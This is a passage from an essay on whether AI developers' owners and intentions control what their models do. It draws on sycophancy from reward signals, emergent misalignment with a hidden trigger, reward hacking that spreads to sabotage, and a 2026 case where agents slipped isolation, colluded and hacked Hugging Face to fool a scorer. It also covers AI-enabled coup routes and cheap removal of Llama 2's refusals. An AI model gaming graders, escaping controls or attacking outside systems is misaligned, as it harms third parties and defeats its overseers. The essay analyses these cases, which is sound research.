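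xAI says employees also changed Grok without the owner's approval. In February 2025 an xAI engineer instructed it to ignore sources that accused Musk of spreading misinformation. In May, after a change that xAI called unauthorised, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Grok followed its instructions both times, so these episodes count against premise 2 rather than premise 3. The claim that the owner didn't approve the changes rests on xAI's word, and the company has an obvious reason to blame an employee.

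Despite this effort, Grok may not be very different from its rivals. PsyPost describes a comparison in which Grok assessed ten polarising statements much as GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did. Ten statements are too few to be conclusive, and each update can change the answers. But the companies train on much of the same text and want many of the same customers, so very similar answers would not be surprising.

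Musk's preference for fewer restrictions probably had more effect than his politics. At the start of 2026, Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, when X users asked it to undress them in photographs. xAI limited the feature on X to paying subscribers and later said it had blocked such edits. The users chose the victims, but xAI had already marketed a "spicy" setting for sexual content. An owner who cared more about preventing such images could have blocked them from the beginning.

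### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. When OpenAI later removed GPT-4o itself, users protested because they missed its warmth.

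There is good evidence that OpenAI did not intend the flattery. In the February version of its Model Spec, it had told its models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward signal to post-training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

A small change in the weights given to different parts of a reward can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose that a frank answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for users' approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the reward and approval for the rest, the frank answer gets 7.2 and the flattering one 6.6, so training favours frankness. If quality counts for only 60 per cent, the frank answer gets 6.4 and the flattering one 7.2. Training then favours flattery, even though nobody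 has told the model to flatter and quality still counts for more than approval.

A few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off before the update was released. OpenAI released it anyway because the standard tests looked good and a trial group of users seemed to like it. The company had no test for flattery. Its stated intention conflicted with its interest in pleasing customers, and that interest shaped the model because it was easier to measure. The intention prevailed within days, but only after the public had complained.

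### Emergent misalignment

OpenAI's model flattered users because its training rewarded something close to flattery. Training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions about other subjects.

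The retrained model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did this on the same questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent. That is probably the better guide to how widespread the change was, since the researchers chose the eight questions partly because they were revealing.

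The problem did not appear in two control experiments. One trained the model on secure code. The other used the same insecure code, but the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class, so the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. The model's later behaviour therefore depended on the purpose that the examples implied, whatever the people training it intended. Betley and colleagues also produced a model that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a certain phrase. Ordinary tests would have missed the misbehaviour.

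A developer that would never train a model on deceptive code may still reward bad behaviour without noticing. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more likely to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging research code. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated.

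OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to undo most of the damage in a model like Betley's. Premise 3 may therefore hold again once a developer has found the problem, but it is much more doubtful for problems that no one has thought to look for.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of a developer's aims failing to shape its models' behavior happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, taking many steps without a person approving each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of OpenAI's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that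 no human directed".

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the most common aim in the agents' recorded reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI says that its scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

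The agents were hacking because OpenAI had told them to, but it had not told them to attack another company. Many noted that the attack was outside their task and then joined in, while others noted this and refused. OpenAI's instructions therefore affected what the agents did, but not reliably.

OpenAI's explanation resembles the account of reward hacking. During a training run that contributed to the main model, the agents increasingly looked for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and were rewarded for it. OpenAI thinks this may have encouraged similar behaviour in July. The test's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved and that may have been impossible. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A developer that rewards success and gives its agents no good way to give up should perhaps expect some of them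 to cheat.

The evidence shows what happened more clearly than why. METR took no payment and had access to about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions, but its investigators spent only six days on site and left much of the analysis to AI systems that they call unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says its report notes any omission important to its conclusions. Neither investigation retrained the model without the suspect rewards to see whether the behaviour disappeared. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for experiments of this kind, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and observe what changes.

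The tests had run without many of the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that adding ChatGPT's system prompt and the software that normally surrounds the model could reduce its tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. This is strong evidence that a developer can get much closer to what it wants by using every means it has. It is less reassuring for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents. A hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven, though seven would have found it much harder to divide up the work.

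### What the developer still chose

A defender of the ownership view can reply that companies decide how to build, test and release their models. OpenAI chose to train a very persistent model and to test its hacking skills with fewer safeguards than its customers get. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI also chose to reward thumbs-up ratings, and xAI chose to tell Grok to be willing to offend.

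This reply is correct, and it saves premise 2. These companies could decide what to build and when to withdraw it, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack. But anyone who argues that OpenAI is responsible because it ran a model it could not reliably direct has to give up premise 3. Premise 4 then fails too, as with Garzón's argument, unless it is reworded to say only that the effect follows from the owner's decision to run the machine.

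That weaker claim still partly passes the counterfactual test. OpenAI says that if its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning had been running during the tests, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A company that cared more about containment might have had it running. The owner's priorities therefore affected whether the agents harmed anyone outside the company, even if they do not explain why the agents behaved as they did.

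It is less clear that OpenAI knowingly accepted the risk. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using forbidden channels and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. Unlike a single owner, a large company may take a risk that nobody decided to take, because some people know about the danger while those who could stop the work do not.

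The reply also works better for effects that people notice quickly. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days, and Musk could have one embarrassing answer changed almost at once, because everyone could see what was wrong. An owner has much less chance to correct behaviour that appears only under unusual conditions, as in Betley's model with the hidden trigger, or that does its damage before anyone notices. A developer with better intentions would look harder for such behaviour, but those intentions would not be enough to train a model that never behaves that way.

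## Who controls the frontier AI developers, and whether a founding purpose lasts

How hard a developer looks for dangerous behaviour in its models depends on who runs the company and what they want. Premises 1 and 2 are that these people have a settled aim and can act on it, and either could be false. A founder who writes a public-spirited mission may later lose control of the company or change his mind about the mission.

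### Who could dismiss the chief executive

To learn who controls a developer, it is more useful to ask who elects the directors, as Means did, and who could remove the chief executive against his will than to read the mission statement, which offers little evidence of control. In late 2026 the answers differed widely among five leading American developers.

| Developer | Who elects the directors | Who could remove the chief executive |
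|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | The directors, whom the foundation can replace |
| **Anthropic** | A trust elects four of seven, and the founders' votes decide the other three | The directors, including the trust's four acting alone |
| **Google** | Shareholders of its parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes | The directors, whom Page and Brin can replace if they agree |
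| **Meta** | Shareholders, among whom Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60 per cent of the votes | In practice, nobody but Zuckerberg |
| **xAI** | Shareholders of its parent, SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds most of the votes | In practice, nobody but Musk |

The founders of Google and Meta keep control through shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder holds 14 that carry ten votes each, while the others carry one each. He has 140 votes against 86, so he can outvote all the other shareholders even though they own 86 per cent of the company. Zuckerberg's position at Meta is close to this.

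Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve concerns about it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Mark Zuckerberg's votes protected him from his investors but did not prevent this expense for the company. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that opponents have also gone to court in Delaware over a change to Meta's shares that would preserve his control.

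Musk has as much power at xAI, and its stated purpose did not last long. He registered the company in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its purpose. He later merged xAI into SpaceX, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. Premise 2 holds at xAI about as well as it can in any company, but premise 1 looks doubtful.

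The leaders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, had a distinct purpose but no votes at Google to defend it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, still runs the laboratory, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, can replace him.

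### OpenAI from charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI provides the longest test of whether a founding purpose survives. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others started it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. They said they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and they encouraged their researchers to publish. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that they also wanted to overtake Google, then the leader in the field. The non-profit's directors had formal control and no investors to oppose them.

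The founders soon decided that donations would not pay for the computers they needed. By 2017 they were discussing a for-profit company but disagreed about who would control it. OpenAI's lawyers later claimed that Musk had pushed for such a company himself, tried to gain control of it, and left in 2018 when he failed. They also said he had registered a company for this purpose through his family office, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk says he believed Altman's reassurances about the charity. Whoever is right, the founders agreed that they should benefit humanity but not on who should have the power to do it, and Altman's side won.

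In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary with a limit on investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the limit would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested 13 billion dollars between 2019 and 2023 and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. The non-profit's board kept formal control, but the new structure created investors and employees who could lose a great deal of money if the board put the mission first.

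#### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the non-profit's six directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned in protest. Microsoft offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who followed, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed it. Altman returned within days, and three of the four left the board.

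Means's test of control is who can actually choose the board. By that test, the staff and Microsoft controlled OpenAI that week, although neither had a vote. Their motives are harder to establish. Employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at 86 billion dollars, and the dismissal put the deal at risk. But the directors had given them almost no reasons for it, so an employee who cared only about the mission might also have preferred a leader he trusted to the board. The episode is strong evidence that a board's legal powers may not be enough to control a company, but weaker evidence that money defeated the mission.

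#### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Under the plan, OpenAI's non-profit would have lost control of the subsidiary. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control, and the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation that October.

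The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors and received about 26 per cent of its shares. Microsoft received about 27 per cent. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a promise that the directors would consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security, and that a committee of the foundation could stop the release of a model. The officials secured the foundation's formal control, and the investors got rid of the limit on their returns.

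Critics of the deal noted that nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. The deal may also not last. Fortune (2026) quotes one sceptic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it because the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. OpenAI has been preparing for a stock-market listing, which analysts thought might slip into 2027.

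#### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI 38 million dollars, sued in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of stealing a charity and asked the court to remove them, undo the restructuring, and make OpenAI pay more than 130 billion dollars to its non-profit. The trial began in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and the jury thought he had known the relevant facts by 2021. The judge adopted the jury's finding and dismissed the claims.

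OpenAI's lawyer said the verdict confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk replied that the judge and jury had not ruled on the merits of the case, and he announced an appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. He is right that the jury did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken their duty to the original mission, so the verdict is not evidence either way about whether the purpose survived.

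OpenAI's defenders have a reasonable case that its founding purpose has lasted. The foundation still appoints the directors, and a charity that had refused investment could not have built the leading models, whatever it hoped to do with them. Two law professors testified that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit arm, and CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports testimony that the arm had created about $200 billion in value for the non-profit.

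Almost any successful AI company could claim to benefit humanity. OpenAI's more specific commitments of 2015 are easier to check, and they did not last. The company now needs to generate financial returns, and in 2023 it released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size or training data. Its charitable origin still makes a large difference to who gains, since an ordinary company would not have given a quarter of its shares to a foundation. But it is much harder to identify a model that OpenAI would have built differently without that origin.

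### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started their company in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. But they thought this legal form was not enough, because Delaware law lets directors consider the public's interests but allows only shareholders to elect, remove or sue them. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argues that this lack of accountability to the public matters most when a company harms outsiders without their consent, as a polluting factory does, and it expects AI to cause unusually large harms of this kind.

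Anthropic's trust is meant to make directors answer to people with no financial stake in the company. It is supposed to have five trustees. Anthropic's board chose the first five, and trustees now serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. They hold a special share that lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. They also receive notice of certain major actions, though Anthropic does not expect them to intervene in ordinary business.

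The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves. They would have to persuade their four directors to do it, or replace any who refused. This would be slower than dismissing him directly, but four of the seven votes would be enough.

#### The founders' share

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising 81.3 billion dollars at 83 dollars a share, the largest such sale on record according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Buyers received one vote per share but cannot outvote the founders. The seven founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide. The business partners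 that own some of the largest stakes mostly hold shares with no general vote, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The founders' share was a late addition. The Legal 500 compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no such share and left control with the trust. In the later version, the founders' extra votes have no expiry date. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's. Once most of the founders have left, the share disappears and directors serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

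A defender can say that this protects the mission, since an investor who wanted faster growth would have to get past both the founders and the trustees. Power is also less concentrated than at SpaceX, because no single founder can decide alone. But the founders added the protection for themselves, and it would work just as well if their aims changed.

#### Whether the trust could win a dispute

The trust has used its power to elect directors, including Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Nobody has publicly reported that it removed a director or overruled the management. The trustees and the management may agree, or the trustees may be reluctant to intervene, and an outsider cannot tell which.

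Before the listing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Amodei, could break ties. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, Amodei would have decided the outcome. The trust could have prevented this by filling its vacant seat.

The trustees have also changed. The original five included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety, but by July 2026 only Neil Buddy Shah, a global health specialist, remained. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined that month. The other two trustees at that point were Richard Fontaine, who works on national security, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety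 body. That would matter most in a dispute over whether a model was safe to release, because the trustees might have to rely on the company's own experts.

The most serious criticism is that the trust may not last. Anthropic describes it as an experiment and includes "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust gains power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic would not publish the percentages, and infers that they would probably look bad. Secrecy is a reason for suspicion, but companies also keep harmless agreements private. A way to correct mistakes is sensible in an untried structure, and a trust that nobody could change would be dangerous if the trustees behaved badly.

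After reading the prospectus, thezvi concluded that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. If that is right, Anthropic has formalized the power that OpenAI's staff used informally in 2023. Trustees who tried to remove a popular chief executive could then be defeated legally as well as in practice. They would still have a good chance of succeeding if the founders were divided or the staff agreed with them.

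#### The interests that come with the money

The people in control also have interests that any successors would share. Each founder's shares and options were worth about 20 billion dollars at the offering price, based on the holdings reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which is good evidence of their intentions. But a founder who keeps the pledge would still have about four billion dollars, and would have more to give away if the share price rose.

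Anthropic has also committed to about 895 billion dollars of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with 70 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was 33 billion. It had 132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could still pay its bills if the board suspended sales for a few months. It might not be able to pay them during a long suspension, and trustees would face that constraint even though they own no shares.

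Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure". The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the statement's signatories included two Nobel laureates and a founder of xAI, and that one of their complaints was a weakened safety policy. Both statements are about what the company will do under pressure. Its governance documents cannot settle that, just as OpenAI's did not show what would happen in November 2023.

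### When orders no longer need people

The staff could reverse OpenAI's decision because the company was worth little without them. Rulers have also depended on others' cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power planned to storm the Russian parliament, but commanders of elite units refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader no longer needs people who might refuse. The authors worry about three ways in which a small group could gain such power:

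- A head of state or of a company could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him alone.
- Someone could secretly train a loyalty into systems that other institutions then adopt. If those systems helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep for themselves the systems that are best at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

If they are right, control of an AI company could matter far more than control of a railway or a television network. Sinclair still needed newsreaders, some of whom resigned, and the managers who bought automatic machine tools still needed operators. An owner of obedient AI would need to persuade fewer people, so premise 2 would be truer of that owner than of almost anyone before. The effects would then depend heavily on the owner's character, as the good-steward version of the ownership view assumes.

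OpenAI's crisis would probably have gone differently if AI systems had done the work of its 770 employees. A threat to leave would have had no force, and whoever controlled the systems' instructions and passwords would have won. That might have been the board, which would have made the non-profit's purpose safer. It might equally have been Altman, who could have continued to run the company until a court stopped him. Removing the need for employees' cooperation therefore favours whoever has access to the systems, who may not be the chief executive.

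The argument assumes, among other things, that AI can replace nearly everyone whose refusal would matter. That includes people who use force, and replacing them requires drones or robots as well as software. Mint reports that Claude accounted for more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, but this doesn't show that a company could run without programmers, let alone a country without police. *Control and the Dark Side of Technological Progress* (Arnet, 2026) describes how Iran's government used face recognition, AI and internet blackouts to crush protests, with at least 7,000 deaths. The technology helped the government find people and silence them, but the government still needed men who were willing to shoot.

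The systems also have to obey, and the attack on Hugging Face is good reason to doubt that they will. A disobedient system might thwart a would-be dictator, but nobody should count on it to disobey for the right reasons.

The main objection is that other people would have powerful AI too. The head of a company has no army, and he depends on electricity, chips and data centres that a government can cut off. Rival companies have comparable systems that could help detect or resist him. To succeed, he would need a large lead or would have to act before anyone noticed. This is a strong objection to the idea that a company could seize a country on its own in the near future. It is weaker against a head of state, who already commands an army and can demand access to the best systems, and it does not help much if the systems everyone uses have the same secret loyalty.

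Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, checking them for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. An AI system's refusal would then take the place of a soldier's refusal to follow orders. But the developer trains the system, so someone outside the company would have to be able to check how it was trained.

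Arnet's essay suggests why good intentions would not replace such checks. He distinguishes restraints such as courts, elections and competitors from discretion, where people are safe only because the powerful choose not to harm them. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that a slave with a permissive master is still not free. On this view, a conscientious owner of obedient AI might do much good, but everyone else would still have reason to object to his power over them.

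## Whether an AI developer can hold back alone

Even a company whose founders keep control and still believe in their mission has to deal with rivals, customers and governments. Premise 2 of the ownership view is that owners can act on their aims. For an AI developer, restraint is the hardest aim to act on, because the developer may lose business to competitors if it trains a model later, releases it to fewer people or refuses some uses of it.

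### The good-steward argument

Many founders of AI companies thought the technology was dangerous but argued for building it anyway. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI's launch announcement that December made a similar case more politely, saying that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

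Anthropic's founders still accepted the argument after they left OpenAI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei calls humanity's transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. He concluded that a careful company could reduce the danger from the whole industry, not only from its own models.

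The argument claims that owners' intentions do not determine whether powerful AI arrives but do much to determine how it goes. These claims are compatible, but the competition that supports the first can weaken the second. AI is inevitable only if so many companies and countries want it that one of them dropping out would make little difference, and a company with that many rivals may be unable to take much care without falling behind. Both claims can be true if competition is strong enough that someone will build the technology but weak enough for a careful builder to survive, or if rivals copy the careful builder's methods.

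In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the claim about arrival. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. This is a good reply to the view that the present speed of development is fixed, but a less convincing reply to Altman's email, since one country's regulations would not stop another from building AI.

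Even if both claims are true, it does not follow that careful people should build AI, because their doing so may make careless rivals hurry. Suppose that a careless company would build powerful AI with a 20 per cent chance of disaster if it had no competition. A careful company then enters the field and builds it first half the time, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, but the careless company now hurries to keep up. If hurrying raises the careless company's risk to 24 per cent, the overall risk is 17 per cent, the average of 10 and 24, so the careful company has made disaster less likely. If hurrying raises it to 36 per cent, the overall risk is 23 per cent, so the careful company has made disaster more likely, despite being far more careful than its rival.

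Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he argues that a careful leader starts a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. In the example, the careless company's risk would then fall below 20 per cent. Amodei says he asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such messages. This is his own account of his company's influence, and the candidates had a reason to please him, as the blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Thezvi's more serious objection is that competing for the lead prompts rivals to compete for it too. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in front, though a less powerful one.

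The industry's history gives the critics some support. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they did not trust Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted to build more carefully, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. People who worried about a race kept adding competitors to it. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to prevent this by promising to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. Such a promise has little effect if no company regards its rivals as careful enough.

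Anthropic has also tried holding back. By its own account, it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, Google rushed to produce a competitor, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. Waiting may have delayed the chatbot boom by some months, but it also let a rival become the best-known name in the field, which can persuade a company not to wait next time.

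### Promises that the companies withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. It dropped that promise in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

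Anthropic's old promise depended on how dangerous its models were, while the new policy also depends on how close its rivals are. The same founders ran the company throughout, so a change of leadership cannot explain the revision. The revision is fairly strong evidence that competition limits what even a company founded for safety will commit to. It is weaker evidence about what such a company can do, because a company can also use competition as a convenient excuse, and Anthropic delayed training a model later that year although no promise required it to.

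Google also reversed a commitment, but the explanation is different. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on software for analysing military drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military uses a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014.

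Competition hardly forced Google to drop its promise not to work on weapons. Google earns most of its money from advertising, and keeping the promise would not have lost it many advertisers. Its leaders could have kept the promise but decided they no longer wanted to, whether because the world had become more dangerous or because military contracts had become more attractive. The case counts against premise 1, that owners have a settled aim, more than against premise 2.

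### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that Amodei said the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon unrestricted access. He argued that current AI was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and accepted that operational decisions belonged to the military.

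In March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. Officials had traditionally reserved the label for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries. It bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court and got opposite results.

In August a federal judge in California struck down one of them. The judge found it invalid under the statute and an unconstitutional attempt to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation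 of Anthropic*, 2026).

The two courts differed partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will tamper with a system, while the one in Washington covers "any person". The majority in Washington did not find that Anthropic meant any harm. It said, in a line quoted in Anthropic's petition, that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges pointed to Claude's refusal to answer questions from one agency's researchers, and to Anthropic's claim that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. They thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if a model refused during a battle.

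The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivering it. But the majority held that the way Anthropic trained the model could still constrain the department's operations, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes. The court thus treated the developer's influence over its model as lasting, and as a reason to let the customer reject the model.

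Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force.

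#### What the refusal changed

Anthropic was able to refuse, so premise 2 holds for its own conduct. It could also afford to refuse, because the whole contract was worth less than 1 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, although losing business from defence contractors may cost it much more. A company that depended on the Pentagon would have lost far more money by refusing on the same principle.

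The military could still get AI from other companies after Anthropic's refusal. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was quickly moving its classified work to other suppliers and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use. If these models do everything that Anthropic refused to allow, Anthropic's intentions determined who supplied the technology but not how the military used it.

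The new suppliers may have limits too. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound much like the limits over which Anthropic lost its contract. Perhaps the administration objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's public campaign for them, which would fit the California judge's finding of retaliation. In that case, Anthropic may have partly achieved its aims through a rival. Or perhaps OpenAI's contracts leave the Pentagon more say over what the limits mean, in which case the Pentagon found a more accommodating supplier.

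Governments can also hold back a developer that wants to go ahead. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided that the model had similar capabilities. The US government restricted Anthropic's models within a few months of punishing the company for limiting their use.

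### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, gives up much of its control over the model. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy, and the developer cannot see what people ask that copy, change its standing instructions or withdraw it the way OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

It also can't stop people from retraining the copy. Meta had trained the chat version of its Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of those refusals by briefly training the model further on examples of a model complying, using one graphics processor and less than 200 dollars. Meta had spent far more on making the model safe, but anyone who wanted to undo that work could start from the finished model.

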